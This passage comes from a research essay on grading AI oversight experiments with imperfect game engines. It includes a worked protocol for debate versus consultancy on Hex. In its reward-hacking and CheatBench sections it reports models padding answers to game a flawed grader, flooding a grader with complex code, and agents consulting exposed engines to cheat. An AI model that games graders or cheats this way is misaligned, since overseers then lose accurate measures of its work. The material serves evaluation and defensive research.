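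If the engine's error rate $e$ is 5%, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 86%, and 80% as 77%. The ten-point difference between the two overseers shrinks to nine points because the engine's errors multiply every difference by $1-2e$. Detecting the smaller difference with the same reliability takes about 50% more positions.

An experimenter who knows $e$ can solve the formula for $a$. If the tests show only that $e$ is at most 5%, a measured accuracy of 86% means the true accuracy is between 86% and 90%. Without the assumption of independence, the range is 81% to 91%, because each wrong verdict can raise or lower the score by one answer.

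*Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models with imperfect judges, uses a more general formula:

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,a$$

TPR is the share of right answers that the grader marks as right, and FPR is the share of wrong answers it marks as right. If an engine marks 99% of an overseer's right answers and 20% of its wrong answers as right, an overseer with a true accuracy of 90% would score 91%, although the engine misjudges only about 3% of the positions. If the engine's errors were independent of whether the overseer was right, they could not raise a score that is already above 50%.

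These two rates depend on which mistakes the overseer makes, because the engine grades each answer against its own verdict. The experimenter therefore can't measure the rates once and use them for every oversight method.

### When the engine and the agent make the same mistakes

In easy positions, the agent, the overseer and the engine will usually all be right. The engine's errors are concentrated in the hard positions, which are also where the agent and the overseer tend to disagree. Suppose an engine misjudges 50 of 1,000 positions, and 40 of those are among the 200 in which the overseer disagrees with the agent. Its error rate is 5% overall but 20% in the disagreements, where oversight matters most. If the overseer is right in 80% of the disagreements, grading with the engine will give a figure of about 68%, even if the engine's errors are random within that group.

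The engine's grading errors probably won't be random if the agent resembles the engine. An experimenter might use KataGo with few visits as the agent and KataGo with many visits as the oracle. When both misjudge a position, the engine grades an overseer who believes the agent as right and one who catches the mistake as wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this effect in language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their designs differed. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The problem is worse with only two possible verdicts,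 because two wrong answers always match.

The effect matters most when one oversight method encourages the overseer to trust the agent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared consultancy with debate. In consultancy, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it before a weaker judge. Debate adds a critic that says whether it agrees. Debate made the judge more accurate for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. They used programming problems and logic puzzles that a program can check. If an engine that shared the proposer's errors had graded the answers, it would have counted some of the judge's correct rejections as mistakes.

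Here is how this could reverse a result, with 1,000 positions and an engine that misjudges 50 of them:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right, among the 950 positions the engine judges correctly | 840 | 830 |
| Overseer right, among the 50 positions the engine misjudges | 10 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| Accuracy according to the engine | 88% | 84% |
| Accuracy after correcting for independent errors | 92% | 88% |

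Debate is really two points better, but the engine puts it four points behind. The correction for independent errors doesn't help, because it assumes that the overseer is right as often in the misjudged positions as in the others. If $s$ is the share of misjudged positions in which the overseer is right, the measured accuracy is

$$a + e(1-2s)$$

Here $s$ is 20% for consultancy and 80% for debate. An experimenter can measure $s$ only where exact answers are available.

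Wrong labels have reversed the result of at least one comparison. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the judge model JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers. On the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. After human reviewers corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 led with 98.3% to JEV's 95.8%. The corrected scores are imperfect too, because they depend on which answers the reviewers checked.

Some researchers test their results by flipping labels at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, did this 1,000 times, and its ranking of models stayed stable. Shared errors produce systematic bias, which, as the paper acknowledges, such a simulation can't rule out.

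There is a reason to be less worried about comparisons than about single scores. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark for computer code, points out that a wrong label affects every model's score at once, so much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With yes-or-no verdicts, it cancels completely wherever two methods lead to the same answer. Let $D$ be the share of positions in which the methods lead to different answers, and $\varepsilon$ the engine's error rate on those positions. The measured difference between the methods can then be off by at most

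$$2D\varepsilon$$

In the table above, just 30 wrong verdicts could account for the whole six-point swing. An experimenter who can solve only some positions exactly should therefore start with the ones where the methods disagree.

### Scoring games and rewarding an agent

So far, the engine has only graded answers after the fact. It evaluates whatever positions the experiment produces, and its errors don't influence what the agent does. But if the engine's grade is the agent's reward, training will favor any behavior that the engine wrongly grades as good.

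Rings and gifts hardly ever come up in ordinary play. That is a good argument for letting an engine that misjudges them grade ordinary games, if grading is all it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* supports the argument with a conjecture that KataGo goes wrong because the attacker's games look very different from those it trained on. KataGo without search won three of 250 games against the early passing attack, but after its last move in every game it put its winning chances above 99.5%.

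However, once the engine's verdict is used as a reward, ordinary play no longer determines which positions come up. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's games contains a kind of position that the engine misjudges in the agent's favor, and each round of training raises the odds of such a game by 10%. After 97 rounds, about half of the games will contain one. This can happen only if the agent comes across the error, which it may never do in a short training run.

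*Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports a similar case with another AlphaZero-type Go program. An opponent trained to beat the program steered it to a board that it evaluated as a certain win until both sides passed and it lost. In one instance, more search lowered its estimate for the final pass from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that the program played it anyway.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on a flawed grader. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out exactly which facts decided each one. The researchers trained copies of the model on different flawed graders while an exact grader scored every answer in the background.

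One flawed grader checked whether the facts cited were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, it gave the model a score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough. Training on the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871. A grader with random errors made training less effective but did not lead the model to pad.

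Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two answers and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the type of failure that followed, but they did not reliably predict how much damage it would do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly aims to find out before training which known flaws in language-model judges a model will learn to exploit.

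For a game engine, the equivalent is to list the false claims it accepts and ask whether the agent could learn to make them often. Accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one because, as Elasky and colleagues note, it teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a true claim only withholds a reward.

An experimenter can also exploit an engine's errors by accident, without training the agent. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 false claims about different positions and submits the one the engine rates highest. If the engine accepts 0.1% of false claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is 63%.

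*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports such a flaw, discovered only after the grader was used as a reward. The agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading. Adding a style check solved the problem. The paper also reports tests of the grader on correct solutions altered in ways known to keep or destroy correctness.

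### How published experiments check their engines

*CheatBench*, published in September 2026, uses KataGo to check its twenty Go positions but says this check was not a proof. KataGo is also the agent's opponent and decides the result, because the agent wins only if KataGo resigns within eight of the agent's moves.

An error by KataGo could therefore change the number of wins, but it would have little effect on the benchmark's main measurement, which is whether agents cheat. A separate judge decides that from the agent's actions, such as asking an exposed engine for a move. A position that is really lost might still encourage cheating if honest play looked hopeless. In a related chess test, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of runs when the prompt asked it to beat the best chess programs, and in 15% when the prompt mentioned "other players" instead.

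Other Go studies from 2026 differ in how much they trust KataGo. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats its win rates and score estimates at 2,000 visits as ground truth. *TsuGO* (2026), which tests language models on life-and-death problems, calls KataGo at 200 visits a "search reference" and runs a second search program alongside it. Cerioli describes KataGo as an "evaluative oracle" and compares its predictions of who would own each point with Leela Zero's. This comparison can reveal quirks of a single network, but probably not the errors with rings that networks share.

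*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested whether a Go language model recognizes atari, a move that threatens to capture a group on the next turn, and whether it knows when such a move is worth playing. The rules determine whether a move is atari, so a simple program supplied the correct answers for the first test. KataGo was needed only for the second, where it estimated the values of moves at 1,000 visits. In the comparisons with a clearly better move, that move had to be at least four points ahead, so small errors by KataGo are unlikely to reverse them.

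KataGo's win rates were also part of the model's training data, so the test would count any errors the model had copied from KataGo as correct. Chen and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. They do warn that 45.2% of the win rates in the training data were below 1% or above 99%, which makes it hard to tell good moves from bad ones in lopsided positions.

In chess, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) checked Stockfish at several time and depth limits against the known solutions to 1,000 puzzles before using it as a reference. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which strong models learned from a weaker model's answers, did not need an engine for grading because it used the listed solutions to 5,000 puzzles. But listed solutions are not always exact. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* benchmark gives a single best move for each position,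 but those moves were selected using Stockfish.

*DeliChess* (2026), a study of groups discussing chess puzzles, found that Stockfish's raw scores were a poor measure of the benefit of discussion. The average score fell by 0.9 pawns after discussion, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 12.9, although scores rose in 174 of 321 cases and fell in 97. A few extreme scores dominated the average, so the researchers used ranks and other bounded measures.

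Bounded scores can also hide differences between players. Le Mercier and colleagues scored final positions with Stockfish at a fixed search depth of 18 moves, counting each side's moves separately, with a minimum score of −1000. When single models played against a weakened Stockfish, GPT-OSS 120B and a player that moved at random both had a median score of −1000, so comparing medians could not show whether one played better than the other.

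Engels and colleagues didn't use a game engine in their study's games. They first tested their model of oversight on a counting game with a known winning strategy. In Wargames, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash decided whether the simulated AI had escaped. Telling it to be strict and limiting the players to five actions made little difference to the results, but that doesn't show that its decisions were right. In *Deception Chess*, the result came from the game against Komodo 12 itself, but a game's result is weak evidence of which pieces of advice were sound.

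None of these experiments had an overseer judge who was winning a Go or Hex position and then compared the grades with exact solutions.

### A worked protocol

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether debate helps an overseer judge Hex positions better than consultancy does. The agent argues that Black or White is winning. The experiment uses 1,000 positions from separate games on 8×8 boards, where a solver can grade every answer, and another 1,000 on 11×11 boards, where it can't. On 11×11, the main oracle is a neural engine.

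**1. Set an acceptance threshold.** The experimenter decides in advance that debate must be at least five points better to count as an improvement, and that the engine may distort the difference by at most two points. If the two methods lead to different answers in 20% of positions, the engine's error rate on those positions can be at most 5% under the bound $2D\varepsilon$.

**2. Test the engine on the solved board.** The experimenter runs both methods on 8×8 and grades the answers twice, once with the solver and once with the engine alone. The engine passes if the upper limit on its error rate where the methods disagree is below 5%, and if both gradings favor the same method. With 200 disagreements, the engine can make at most four errors and still pass. A pass doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on 11×11, so the later steps check the engine again.

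**3. The engine should be out of the agent's reach.** In the board games of *CheatBench*, the share of runs in which an agent tried to cheat ranged from 0% to 100% across nine agents. If the agent can use tools, the engine should run on a separate machine, and the agent should have no access to the engine's files or verdicts.

**4. Abstain on uncertain verdicts.** On 11×11, the experimenter runs the main engine at two visit counts on both the original position and its 180-degree rotation. A second engine also evaluates the position. If any verdicts differ, or if the main engine's estimate is too close to even, the position counts as unresolved. The experimenter chooses the cutoff for "too close" on 8×8.

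Confidence alone is a weak filter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two judges' shared errors were most frequent among one judge's most confident verdicts. A filter fitted to exact answers may work better. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained one on labeled chess puzzles to predict which of a weak model's answers to trust. Stronger models trained on the selected answers did better in nearly every comparison than those trained on the weak model's most confident answers. An experimenter could fit such a filter to the 8×8 results, though it might not carry over to 11×11.

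Leaving out the unresolved positions could favor one method. Suppose 100 of 1,000 positions are unresolved and the methods disagree on 40 of them. If debate leads by seven points on the other 900, counted as a share of all 1,000, its true lead could be anywhere from three to eleven points, even if every verdict on those 900 is right. The experimenter should therefore run the solver on the 40 disagreements first. Once 30 of them are solved, the other ten can change the lead by at most one point.

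**5. Solve a random subset exactly.** The remaining 900 verdicts may still contain confident errors. The experimenter draws 200 of these positions at random and runs the solver on them, without looking at the overseers' answers. For each method, the corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in S}(t_j - g_j)$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the engine marks the overseer's answer as right and 0 if not, $t_j$ is the solver's mark, and $S$ is the random subset of $k$ positions. Suppose the engine marks 88% of the overseer's answers on the 900 positions as right. In a subset of 200, it accepted six wrong answers and rejected two right ones. The correction is −4/200, or −2 points, which gives 86%. The correction has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

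This works even if the engine shares the agent's errors, because the solver checks a random sample of the engine's verdicts. But if the solver runs out of time on 20 of the 200 sampled positions, those 20 could change the corrected accuracy by up to ten points. It is better to take the experiment's positions from late enough in the game that the solver nearly always finishes, and to report any earlier positions separately as graded by the engine alone. The engine is still useful because the experimenter doesn't have to run a slow solver on all 900 positions.

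**6. Keep a second engine out of training.** If the agent trains on the first engine's verdicts, the experimenter should not use the second engine for rewards or for choosing the best version of the agent. Either use would favor agents that exploit its errors too. Every so often, the experimenter takes new positions from the agent's latest games and grades its claims in three ways. The results might look like this:

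| Stage of training | Claims accepted by the training engine | Claims accepted by the second engine | Claims the solver confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Middle | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| End | 95% | 90% | 78% |

By the end, the agent has found errors that the two engines share. An experimenter who checked only the second engine would have thought that training was still going well. The experimenter should go back to the middle version and treat the tests from before training as out of date, because the agent now produces different positions.

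**7. Publish enough for others to grade the experiment again.** This includes:

- the engines' versions, network files, visits, threads and rules;
- every position with its full game record, and the agent's and overseer's answers;
- each engine's raw estimates, and whether each final verdict is proved, estimated or unresolved;
- the solver's results on the random subset, including the positions where it ran out of time;
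- the accuracy of each method before and after correction, with the full range that the unresolved positions allow;
- any attacks the experimenter tried on the engine, and the compute they took.

*CheatBench* does part of this by fixing the KataGo version and network, which its software downloads and verifies automatically.

In Go, the experimenter has to use exactly solved endgames instead of a solved board in the second step, and limit that part's claims to such endgames. The random subset then also has to come from endgames, so results from the opening and middle game depend on KataGo alone. With full game records, anyone could now use Sanko to regrade 4×7 positions graded with the older values.
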